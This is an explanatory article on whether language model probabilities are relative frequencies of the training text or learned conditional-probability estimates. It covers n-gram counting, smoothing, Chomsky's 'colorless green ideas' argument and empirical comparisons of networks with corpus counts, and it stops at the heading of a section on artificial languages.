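# Frequentist and conditional-probability accounts of what language models compute

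## What a language model outputs, and two ways to describe it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the idea to the late 1940s and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had people guess a text letter by letter. Between 1975 and 1985, Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group at IBM coined the term "language model" for programs that got their probabilities by counting word sequences. Large language models get theirs from a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that developers fit to a huge body of text.

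People commonly describe these probabilities in two ways. In the first, they measure how often words followed one another in the training text. In the second, they come from a function the model has learned, which estimates the probability of the next word after any text, including text nobody had written before. The two descriptions are less opposed than they sound, but explaining where they differ requires some technical concepts.

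### Tokens, scores and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as between about ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. Most English tokens are whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy is split into 27 tokens. The tokens before the one being predicted are called the context, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

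Given the context "So long and thanks for", the network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a single list that summarises the whole context. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. The network multiplies the context's list by the token's list entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is that token's score, or logit.

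Scores can be any numbers, negative ones included, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them:

P(token | context) = exp(score of the token) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax first takes the exponential of each score, giving about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61. It then divides each by their total, roughly 7.5, to get 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities sum to 1 and form the next-token distribution, written P(token | context), where the vertical bar means "given". Since the exponential of any number is positive, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero after every context, however absurd the combination.

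### Choosing a token

The network outputs only the distribution. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token from it to produce text. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. It gives the same text every time for the same context, and that text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44 times in 100 on average. Sampling can produce strange sentences because a real vocabulary holds thousands of unlikely tokens, which together have enough probability to come up fairly often.

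Temperature is a way to tune between these. The procedure divides every score by a number, the temperature, before applying softmax. For the four tokens above, Jurafsky and Martin give these results:

| Token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
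| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

(The zeros are very small numbers after rounding.) A chatbot's answer is the result of draws from a distribution that somebody may have reshaped first. Claims about "the model's probabilities" normally concern the distribution at temperature 1, as do both accounts.

After the procedure picks a token, it appends the token to the context and runs the network again. In the textbook's example, the token is "all", and the network then assigns probabilities of 0.77 to "the", 0.17 to "your", 0.04 to "our" and 0.02 to "of". The loop ends when the procedure picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

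### From tokens to whole strings

Next-token probabilities also fix the probability of longer strings, through the chain rule of probability: multiply the probability of each token given everything before it. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" 0.44, and then gives "the" 0.77. Suppose it next gives "fish" 0.50 (an invented figure). The probability of the three-token continuation "all the fish" is then

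0.44 × 0.77 × 0.50 ≈ 0.17

For a complete text, the product runs from the first token, which has nothing before it, through the end marker. Without the end marker, as Jurafsky and Martin (2024) note in an earlier draft of their book, the probabilities of all one-word strings would sum to 1, as would those of all two-word strings, and so on. The model would then define a separate distribution for each length instead of one distribution over all texts. The chain rule is a theorem that assumes nothing about language, and it holds for any model that conditions on the full context, however the model gets its probabilities.

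### Training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token of existing text from the actual tokens before it, not from its own earlier output. At each position, the software computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "all", which had a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82; if it is "that", which had 0.08, the loss is 2.53. If the model had given the next token a probability of 1, the loss would be 0. The software averages the loss over a batch of text, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and moves on to another batch. The result of this stage is called a pretrained model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens.

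The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the relative frequencies in the training text. Suppose a context occurs four times, and "all" follows it three times and "the" once. A model that gives "all" 0.75 and "the" 0.25 has an average loss of 0.56 there, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.65 for a split of 0.90 to 0.10. Every other split also has a higher loss. The result is general. Aboulalaâ breaks the training objective down by context and shows that, apart from a constant, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from the relative frequencies, with more weight on contexts that occur more often.

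There is a serious argument for the frequency account, based on how neural networks learn. But the argument leaves out the fact that the network cannot treat each context separately. All contexts share one set of parameters, and contexts with similar continuations end up with similar summary lists, so a change made for one of them also changes the predictions for the others.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. When users asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers therefore add post-training, first on example instructions and responses, still with the cross-entropy loss, then on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, and then on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) point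 out that such rewards apply to single responses and not to a distribution, so what the model's output probabilities mean after post-training is a separate question. The accounts below are about pretrained models.

### The two accounts, stated exactly

Write C(x) for the number of times that a sequence x occurs in the training text.

According to the frequency account, the probability that a model gives to token v after context c equals, or nearly equals, the relative frequency of v after c, which is C(c followed by v) ÷ C(c). *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) comes close to making this account a definition. In its example, the conditional probability of "say" after "what is the next word that I am going to" is itself a ratio of two frequencies in a body of text, equal to one half.

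According to the conditional-probability account, training produces a function that takes any context c and returns a probability for each possible next token v. These probabilities estimate the probability of v given c under the source distribution, which is whatever distribution we treat the training text as a sample from. Wagner and Abend describe pretraining this way, as approximating an unknown distribution from samples. Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives a shorter version of the contrast, in which n-gram models, which look only at the last few words, come from counts, and large models come from learning to guess the next word.

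Statistics has a vocabulary that helps here. The estimand is the unknown quantity that somebody wants to know. The estimator is the procedure for getting at it from data, and the estimate is the number that comes out. In a collection of queries to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley, which Jurafsky and Martin use as an example, the word "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times. The estimand is the probability that a user of such a system who has just written "want" goes on with "to". The estimator is the division of one count by the other. The estimate is 608 ÷ 927, or about 0.66. A second collection of queries would have produced a somewhat different estimate by the same estimator, while the estimand would have stayed where it was. (In machine learning the words slide about a little; Wagner and Abend call the trained model itself a "distribution estimator".)

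The relative frequency is one estimator of a conditional probability. It is the maximum likelihood estimator, meaning the value that makes the observed text most probable. Minimising the cross-entropy loss is also maximum likelihood estimation, as Aboulalaâ shows, so counting words and training a network can estimate the same quantity and even be judged by the same criterion. *A Comparison of Two Smoothing Methods for Word Bigram Models*, a thesis on models that predict each word from only the one before it, starts from a table of unknown conditional probabilities. It considers estimating them by relative frequency, but rejects this method because it gives zero to every word pair missing from the text.

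The remaining dispute is about how the number is produced and what happens in new contexts. A tally counts how often v followed the exact context c and divides by C(c), whereas a network computes its answer from parameters that every other context has also shaped. If the context never occurred, C(c) is zero and the ratio is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. If the context occurred but v never followed it, the ratio is 0. If the context occurred exactly once, the ratio is 1 for whatever followed it. A network returns a full distribution in all of these cases, and softmax rules out probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

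The frequency account therefore cannot be exactly true. At best, the model's probabilities are "very close" to the frequencies. Its defenders can still hold that the match is good wherever counts exist, and they may well be right about contexts that occur many thousands of times. But we would expect nearly the same numbers there under both accounts, so a match doesn't favor either account, and the evidence has to come from rare and new contexts.

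### Three meanings of "frequentist"

People often call the first account "frequentist", which can be confusing. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word for n-gram models, whose probabilities come from a body of text "in a frequentist manner", meaning by counting. This is a claim about how a program works, so one can check it by examining the program.

In philosophy, frequentism is a view about what probabilities are. On this view, the statement that a coin has a probability of one half of landing heads is a claim about the share of heads in a long series of tosses. People who reject frequentism may take probabilities to be degrees of belief instead. Neither view implies anything about how a language model works internally.

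Frequentist statisticians judge an estimator by how it would perform if applied to many repeated samples. They consider how far its estimates would fall from the estimand, and whether its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time. These criteria apply to neural networks as well as to tables of counts.

A person can hold one of these commitments without the other. Aboulalaâ defines the target of a language model as a relative frequency, which is how often a sequence occurs among all passages of its length in all the text in a language. That is close to the philosophical view. Yet he rejects using the tally of the training text as the model, because any new text would then have probability zero. Conversely, a statistician who thinks of probabilities as degrees of belief can still count word pairs. So finding that a model does not tally its training text would refute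 the frequency account but not philosophical frequentism.

### Understanding is a further question

Neither account includes a claim about whether language models understand what they read and write, though many people move quickly from one topic to the other. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe one such move, which they call the "redescription fallacy". It is the inference that because pretraining minimises next-token prediction error, these systems only predict tokens and so cannot, for instance, reason. They object partly because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Inferences in the other direction need the same caution. If a model gives good probabilities after a context that nobody had written before, it has generalised beyond its training text, but we cannot tell from the probabilities alone what kind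 of internal process produced them, or whether that process counts as understanding.

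## Counting words, and where counting runs out

The frequency account is exactly true of one family of language models, n-gram models. They predict the next token from counts of what followed the last n − 1 tokens, so their probabilities are relative frequencies by construction. Speech recognisers relied on these models for decades, and someone who learned the subject then and still says that language models count words is repeating a description that used to be fair. Two other facts support the account. N-gram models have ways of handling contexts that never occurred in the training text, and a neural network's training loss is lowest when the network reproduces the counts.

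### N-gram models

In symbols, an n-gram model uses the approximation

P(token | context) ≈ C(last n − 1 tokens followed by the token) ÷ C(last n − 1 tokens)

A bigram model (n = 2) looks back one token, and a trigram model (n = 3) looks back two. Both approximations rely on the Markov assumption that tokens before those make no difference to the next one. This is plainly false of English. After "Walden Pond's water is so transparent that", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a bigram model makes the same prediction as it would after any other "that". Engineers accept the assumption because short contexts recur often enough to count.

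The idea comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which treated a source of text as a random process that picks each symbol with probabilities depending on the symbols before it. Shannon also generated text this way by hand, without drawing up a table. He opened a book at random and wrote down a word, turned to another page and read until he met that word again, wrote down the word that came after it, and then repeated the search with the new word. One of his samples includes the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which is nearly English even though he chose each word using only the one before it. He stopped at word pairs because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

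Longer contexts do improve prediction, though. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had a person guess the next letter in passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. The first guess was right 36 times in 100 with two letters visible, 60 times with fourteen, and 80 times in a similar test with a hundred. The frequency tables available then stopped at sequences of three letters, so they could not have produced these results.

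### Three sentences about pets

Take a corpus, or body of text, of three sentences:

- the cat sat
- the cat slept
- the dog sat

The context "the dog" occurs once in the corpus, followed by "sat". Counting therefore gives "sat" a probability of 1 after "the dog" and "slept" a probability of 0, which makes "the dog slept" impossible based on a single occurrence.

If we treat "cat" and "dog" as a single class and count what follows either word, "sat" follows two of the three times and "slept" once, so "slept" gets 1/3 after "the dog". The grouping has some support in the corpus, since both words follow "the" and precede "sat". The 1/3 is also a relative frequency, but it pools two contexts, whereas the frequency account concerns what followed the exact context. Pooling also makes the model fit the three sentences less well, because "slept" followed "the cat" half the time and the class model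 gives it only 1/3 there.

### Smoothing and backoff

Engineers had to deal with the zeros early on. Ueberla (1994), in *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*, explains why a speech recogniser cannot tolerate them. Users say odd things, and if the language model gives a word a probability of zero, the recogniser cannot transcribe that word even when the user said it. Smoothing takes a little probability from the tokens that followed a context and gives it to those that did not. In the simple version that Ueberla uses, with V for the number of words in the vocabulary and a for a small constant,

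smoothed probability = (1 − V × a) × relative frequency + a

The pet corpus has five different words. If a is 0.02, the probability of "sat" after "the dog" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.02 = 0.92, and the probability of each of the other four words is 0.02.

Backing off, one of the alternatives Ueberla lists, means using a shorter context where the longer one has no data. If "the dog" had never occurred, the model would look up "dog", and if that had never occurred either, it would use each word's overall frequency. Here "the dog" did occur, but "slept" never followed it, so the model first has to set some probability aside. Suppose it sets aside half. "Sat" keeps 0.5, and the other four words share the rest in proportion to their probabilities after "dog". None of the four ever followed "dog" either, so the model uses their overall frequencies. "The" occurs three times in the corpus, "cat" twice, and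 "dog" and "slept" once each, so "slept" gets a seventh of 0.5, or about 0.07.

| Word after "the dog" | Counting | Smoothing | Backoff | "Cat" and "dog" as one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| slept | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| the | 0 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0 |

Smoothing and backoff both remove the zero probability, but neither identifies "slept" as a sensible continuation. With this smoothing, "the dog slept" is as probable as "the dog the", and with this backoff it is only a third as probable. A real corpus would improve the backoff estimate a lot, because "dog slept" would appear after words other than "the". Still, neither method uses the similarity between cats and dogs.

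Appealing to smoothing to defend the frequency account changes its claim. A smoothed probability is close to the relative frequency where the counts are large, but elsewhere it depends on a formula that somebody chose. The account then has to specify which function of the counts gives a model's probabilities. Saying only that they are some function of the counts doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because that is true of anything computed from a text, including by a neural network.

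### How many contexts there are

Jurafsky and Martin use a set of restaurant queries with 9,332 sentences and a vocabulary of 1,446 words, which allows about 2.1 million word pairs. They print the pair counts for eight words chosen to go together, such as "eat", "lunch" and "food". Even among these, 32 of the 64 possible pairs have a count of zero, including "lunch to", which occurs in ordinary phrases such as "lunch to go".

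The gaps grow quickly with the length of the context. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig calculates that a model with a two-word context and a vocabulary of 100,000 words needs 10^15 probabilities, one for every three-word sequence. A training text of 15 trillion tokens would fill only 1.5% of that table even if no sequence repeated. With a 20-token context and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible contexts, of which the same training text could contain at most about 1.5 × 10^13.

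This comparison is a little unfair, because nearly all of the 10^94 sequences are gibberish that no one will ever type. But sensible sentences can also have a count of zero. Jurafsky and Martin warn that even a simple phrase like "Walden Pond's water is so transparent that the" may not appear anywhere on the web, though they add that this one now does. Infini-gram, a recent system that looks up contexts of any length in trillions of tokens, still has counts only for what somebody has already written.

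According to Ueberla, a model that distinguishes more contexts can in principle describe the language better, but it has less data for each context, so its estimates get worse. An n-gram model makes this trade-off by fixing n, usually at a small number.

### Where the two accounts meet

The best argument for the frequency account comes from the training loss. Take one context, and write f(v) for the relative frequency with which token v followed it and q(v) for the probability that the model gives to v. When v comes next, the loss is −ln q(v), and this happens in a share f(v) of cases. The average loss after the context is therefore −Σ f(v) ln q(v), where Σ means adding up over all tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ f(v) ln f(v) splits it into two parts:

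average loss = −Σ f(v) ln f(v) + Σ f(v) ln (f(v) ÷ q(v))

The first part is the entropy of the observed frequencies, which measures how varied the continuations were. It depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from those frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q(v) equals f(v) for every token. In the earlier example, "all" follows the context three times out of four and "the" once. The lowest possible loss there, 0.56, is the entropy, and the extra 0.13 from an even split is the divergence.

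A model that could fit each context separately would reach the lowest possible training loss by reducing every divergence to zero. It would then match the frequency table exactly, or, with a softmax output, as closely as we like. To that extent, training pushes a network towards the counts.

The pet corpus shows the problem with stopping there. On the training text, the table predicts the third word of each sentence better than the class model, with an average loss of 0.46, all of it entropy, compared with 0.64. But on the last word of a new sentence, "the dog slept", the class model has a loss of 1.10, while the table's loss is infinite because it gave that word a probability of zero.

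A context of several dozen tokens usually occurs at most once in a training text, unless it comes from a passage that people copy. If it occurs once, a table of counts gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed it, so the entropy is zero. A table of such long contexts would therefore have almost no training loss. It could reproduce the training text from any sufficiently long excerpt, but it would have no prediction for contexts that don't appear in it.

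### Why a network does not become the table

A network cannot set its probabilities one context at a time, partly because it is too small. Llama 3.1 405B has about one parameter for every 37 tokens of its training text, which at 16 bits per parameter is less than half a bit of storage per token. Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, after allowing for regularities that extend over a hundred letters. Most tokens are several letters long, so by that estimate they carry several bits each. The comparison is rough because web text is more repetitive than the Jefferson biography Shannon used, but it is still hard to see how the network could hold a complete record of what followed every context.

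The other reason is that a token's score depends on the context only through the list of numbers that summarises it. If the network produces the same list for "the cat" and "the dog", it must give the same probabilities after both, and the loss is lowest when these are 2/3 for "sat" and 1/3 for "slept", as in the class model. If the two lists are similar but not identical, the probability of "slept" after "the dog" will typically be between 0 and 1/3. A training step on "the cat slept" also raises the score of "slept" after "the dog", even though "the dog slept" never appears in the text.

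A neural network can learn its own groupings from the training text, without anyone supplying the classes. It represents each context as a list of numbers. When it has too few parameters to treat every context separately, giving similar lists to contexts with similar continuations lowers the loss on many of them at once. The usual reference for this approach is a neural language model that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2003, which learned a list of numbers for each word along with the probabilities. Unlike membership in a class, similarity between lists can be partial, so a network can group "cat" with "dog" for one purpose and with "tiger" for another.

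Sharing can also produce mistakes. If we add "the cat purred" to the corpus, the class model gives "purred" a probability of 1/4 after "the dog". More text might lead a network to separate the two animals for purring while keeping them together for sleeping, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Generalisation here means only that the model has an answer for new contexts and that the answer depends on similar contexts, so we have to test whether the answer is good.

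Norvig has an example, from a discussion of what makes an explanation useful, that also fits the two accounts. When the judges of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with all the others. One can give the number of handshakes by a formula, n × (n − 1) ÷ 2, or by a table with an entry for every n from 0 to 9. The two agree everywhere in that range, and both give 36 for nine judges. If Congress added a tenth judge, the formula would give 45 and the table would have no entry. For a language model, nearly every long context is a tenth judge. (The comparison flatters networks somewhat, since we can prove that the handshake formula is right for ten.)

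### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Long before there were neural language models, the linguist Noam Chomsky used the problem of unseen sentences against statistical models in general. In 1957 he compared two strings of words:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

He wrote that it was fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in an English discourse. Any statistical model would then have to rule out both on the same grounds, yet the first is grammatical, though nonsensical, and the second is ungrammatical. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, add the behavioural argument. English speakers say the first string with normal sentence intonation and remember it after one or two hearings, but they read the second like a list and have trouble recalling it.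 If the two strings are equally probable and speakers still react to them so differently, probability cannot be the basis of grammar.

The step from "never occurred" to "same probability" is weak. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that it assumes, without saying so, that every probabilistic model gives zero probability to events it has not seen. That holds if the model's estimates are relative frequencies, but Pereira calls this a naive method that badly overfits, meaning that it matches the accidents of its sample and so predicts new data poorly. He compares it to fitting a polynomial to a set of measurements. With enough terms, the curve will pass through every point, but it will usually predict the next point badly. In 1953, before Chomsky wrote, I. J. Good had published a remedy, a smoothing method due to himself and Alan Turing.

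Pereira then put the two strings to a model. It was a bigram model that passes from one word to the next through a hidden class:

P(next word | word) = Σ P(class | word) × P(next word | class)

The sum runs over 16 classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an ordinary bigram table has 2.5 billion entries, while this model would need only about 1.6 million numbers. Nobody labels the words as nouns or verbs. The training procedure, expectation–maximisation, alternates between estimating which classes were involved in each word pair and recalculating the probabilities from those estimates. Pereira reports that, after training on newspaper text, the model gave the first string a probability about 200,000 times that of the second. He claims only that a very simple model can meet "Chomsky's particular challenge", and the result establishes that.

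Chomsky's sentence was by then famous enough that it might have appeared in the newspapers, so Norvig repeated the test with books published from 1800 to 1954. His model was cruder than Pereira's, with no classes and a simple smoothing method that adds a fixed amount to every count. The grammatical string still came out about 10,000 times more probable. Sprouse and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to Chomsky, also concede the point and give a ratio of about 38 from trigram probabilities. The ratio evidently depends a great deal on the model and the text, but the grammatical string was more probable in all three tests.

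Norvig's version matters for the frequency account because his model is little more than a table of counts. Chomsky's pair of sentences is a problem only for unsmoothed counting, so it gives no reason to think that a model needs classes or a neural network.

Chomsky had a better argument against n-gram models, which Norvig accepts. In "I never, ever, ever fiddle around with electrical equipment" and "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment", the verb has to agree with the first word, however many "evers" come between them. For any n, enough "evers" will put "I" or "she" outside the context the model uses. Smoothing and backoff don't help, because the model has already discarded the word that determines the verb's form. Norvig replies that this is an objection to one kind of probabilistic model and that others can handle the sentences. A large language model also has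 a maximum context length, so an absurdly long run of "evers" would exceed it. But its context is long enough for any sentence a person would write, which is possible only because the model does not store a separate entry for each context.

Norvig was replying to Chomsky's complaint at MIT in 2011 that the field now counted "approximating unanalyzed data" as success. In 1969, Chomsky had called the probability of a sentence a useless notion. Norvig grants that it is hard to learn from a model with billions of parameters by inspecting it, but he argues that accurate description has always been a large part of science and that probabilities capture distinctions that a purely grammatical verdict misses. For example, both of Chomsky's strings are far less probable than "Effective green products sell well", but a grammar that sorts strings into grammatical and ungrammatical puts the first of them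 in the same category as that sentence.

Sprouse and colleagues tested this kind of graded measure by comparing people's ratings of sentences with the output of two models, a trigram model and an early type of neural network. The sentences came from a linguistics journal, a syntax textbook and all 120 orderings of Chomsky's five words. The models accounted for between 13% and 31% of the gradations in the ratings, which existing grammars do not try to explain. But they did 43% to 49% worse than those grammars at separating acceptable from unacceptable sentences, and 12% to 35% worse on sets of sentences that differ in a single grammatical property. Both models are tiny by current standards, so these figures can't be applied to large language models, but they do suggest that getting Chomsky's words in the right order was a rather easy test.

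### Who holds the frequency account

Researchers who assert the frequency account of large language models are hard to find. *Language processing in humans and computers* comes closest by defining a conditional probability as a ratio of two frequencies, but this definition does not describe what any trained network computes. Chomsky assumed that a statistical model must give every unseen string the same probability, but he was arguing against such models.

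The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give the clearest statement of the account, which they reject, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They describe a "deflationary view" on which large models are n-gram models at an unprecedented scale that count, for instance, how often "dog" and "cat" each follow "The best pet is a". A footnote attributes the view to four works, including Bender and Koller (2020) and Bender and colleagues (2021).

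That footnote covers a paragraph containing several claims: that language models have no understanding, that they rely on superficial patterns in text, and that they work by tallying sequences. A person can accept the first two and deny the third. Emily Bender's argument, for example, is about whether a system can learn meaning from text alone, and it would apply equally to a network that generalises well. Beckmann and Queloz are more careful about Millière and Buckner, whom they describe as discussing "without endorsing" the related view that language models work by brute-force memorisation. Showing that networks do not tally sequences would therefore correct a common description of them, but it might not require the best-known sceptics about their understanding to retract anything.

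## Tests of the two accounts on trained models

The frequency account gives no probabilities for what follows a context that never occurred, so testing it on ordinary text requires a rule for such contexts. The obvious rule is to back off to a shorter context that did occur. Researchers have compared this kind of counting with human writing and with the outputs of trained networks. They have also trained networks on artificial languages whose true probabilities they set.

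A network's departures from the counts are not enough to support the conditional-probability account, because a bad copy of the table would also depart from them. If the network has learned a useful estimate, the departures should mostly improve its predictions in contexts with few counts or none, and they should depend on what it has learned from similar contexts.

### Counting with the longest match

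*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) extends counting to contexts of any length. Its program takes a context, finds the longest run of tokens at its end that occurs in the corpus, and computes relative frequencies from the tokens that followed that run. With the three sentences about pets as its corpus, it would shorten "the big dog" to "dog" and give "sat" a probability of 1. A conventional table of five-token sequences for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. The program avoids the table by keeping a sorted index of every position in the corpus, which lets it count a sequence of any length in about 20 milliseconds.

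For the main test, they indexed 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, after removing documents that overlapped too much with the test documents. They then ran the program on human-written documents and counted a prediction as correct if the program gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5. The program was correct for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model that used the same corpus. The median n was 7, including the predicted token, so for at least half of the tokens, the longest preceding context found in the corpus was six tokens or fewer, although the documents ran to as many as 1,024 tokens.

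Relative frequencies did less well as probabilities than as guesses. For more than half of the tokens, the matching run had only one continuation in the corpus, so the program gave that continuation a probability of 1. That continuation was correct in 75% of these cases. In the other 25%, the program had given the actual next token a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. To do well on new text, a model would need to give these single continuations a probability of about 0.75 on average, which cannot be calculated from the counts after the matching run alone.

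Liu and colleagues also compared the program with Llama-2, a family of networks that Meta released in 2023. The two tended to do well on the same tokens, but the correlation was imperfect. Even where Llama-2 gave the actual next token a very low probability, counting was correct more than 20% of the time. A weighted average of the program's probabilities and a network's predicted text better than the network alone, even when the network had 70 billion parameters. It lowered perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, by up to 73%. If the networks had already reproduced the counts, adding the counts should have made little difference. (Meta trained Llama-2 on its own undisclosed collection of text, though, so part of the gain may come from text that those networks never saw.)

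### How closely trained networks follow the counts

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) avoided that problem by taking the counts from each model's own training text. They studied 1,418 versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, most of them saved partway through training. The models included transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, and two other kinds of network. The researchers tested them on sentences from the web, excluding any that occurred in the training text. A word's overall frequency, its n-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it together explained up to 98% of the variation in the log probabilities that the models gave to words.

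The models' probabilities could still differ greatly from the counts, so this result is weaker evidence for the frequency account than it looks. A correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If a model's log probabilities were always half the log relative frequencies, the correlation would be perfect, but a word with a relative frequency of 0.01 would get a probability of 0.1. The 98% is also the highest figure they found, and similarity in meaning is not a count of what followed a context.

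During training, the models' probabilities first came to resemble single-word frequencies, then word-pair counts, and then counts for longer sequences. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. A table of short-sequence counts therefore describes a network fairly well early in training, but describes a large network less well at the end.

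The longest-match program allows a similar comparison without fixing n. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia models, a family of open transformers trained on the Pile. It measured, at different points in training, how well their probabilities for the answers to trivia questions agreed in rank with the program's count-based probabilities. The agreement rose for part of training and then levelled off or dipped slightly, while the models kept getting better at answering the questions. The comparison mostly covers short contexts, because 72% of the matches were at most four tokens long.

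Model size has a similar effect in Jacobs and Grobol (2026), *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*. They used 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", each with at least 100 human completions. The rank correlation between a Pythia model's probabilities and 5-gram scores was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. Larger models also matched the human completions more closely. The models' probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.38 with those completions, compared with 0.18 for the 5-gram scores.

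The models' probabilities still matched people's answers poorly in places. Where three out of four people gave the same word, the best model gave it a probability of only about 0.25. Jacobs and Grobol took their 5-gram counts from Wikipedia rather than the Pile, so the fall from 0.57 to 0.44 is weaker evidence about the frequency account. But Michaelov and colleagues found the same trend with counts from the models' training data.

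Other results suggest that larger networks still draw on the corpus. When Liu and colleagues had models of different sizes write text by always taking the most likely token, the larger models' text matched slightly longer runs in the Pile and agreed more often with the counts. They interpret this as more memorisation and copying. This is compatible with the declining correlation with short sequences, because a model can rely less on the last few words and still recite a long passage. However, the frequency of a passage does not determine whether a model can recite it. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that models had memorised some rare sequences but not some frequent ones.

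### Choosing a rule for every token

A defender of the frequency account might reply that networks still count, but with a more flexible rule than the longest match. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tests how well a large set of counting rules can describe a transformer's predictions. For each of the last seven tokens, a rule either keeps the token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "the tired dog", for example, a rule that replaces "tired" with a wildcard counts what followed "the [any token] dog" in the training data. There are 378 different rules.

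Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, children's stories generated by GPT-4, and ran it on 100 held-out stories. For each token, he picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's. The rule and the model had the same most likely token 78% of the time, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. In one story, "Roxy loved to" continues with "climb", but the model and the closest rule both predicted "play". On Wikipedia, with a larger model, the agreement was 68%.

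These figures are easy to overinterpret because Nguyen chose the rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction. He states that the result is a description, not an explanation, because the method cannot predict which rule will fit. His comparisons roughly indicate how much this selection contributes to the figures.

| Rules available, using up to seven tokens | Same top token as the model |
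|---|---|
| Longest match, fixed in advance | 56.7% |
| Any unbroken run of the latest tokens, length picked afterwards | 65.6% |
| As above, but tokens can also be dropped | 71.1% |
| As above, but with wildcards too | 78.0% |

The 56.7% and the 65.6% come from the same counts. The second figure is higher only because Nguyen could choose the length of the run after looking at the model's prediction. The wildcard rules also pool the counts for many contexts, as the class of "cat" and "dog" did, so a close match with one of these rules is not a match with the relative frequency after the exact context.

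Another of Nguyen's experiments compares the model's predictions with the counts for exact contexts. He took about six thousand seven-token contexts from the training stories and trained five copies of the model on the same text in different orders. As both accounts imply, the more often a context had occurred, the closer the predictions came to the relative frequencies of the tokens that followed it. But how close they came varied widely except after the most frequent contexts. Among contexts that had occurred only once, the predictions were close to the counts for some and had almost no overlap with them for others. Where the five copies agreed with one another, their predictions were usually close to the counts for some run of the most recent tokens, even if the full context was rare.

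A network can also become more like the table, and predict new text worse as a result. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for ten passes through the stories, long enough for its loss on new stories to rise while its training loss kept falling. When he cut its context to a few tokens, its predictions eventually got worse even on the training stories. He thinks the model was using its capacity to memorise whole contexts and losing shorter patterns that carry over to new text.

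The collections are small and simple. Nguyen considers it "intuitively clear" that state-of-the-art models go well beyond n-gram rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

### Languages with known probabilities

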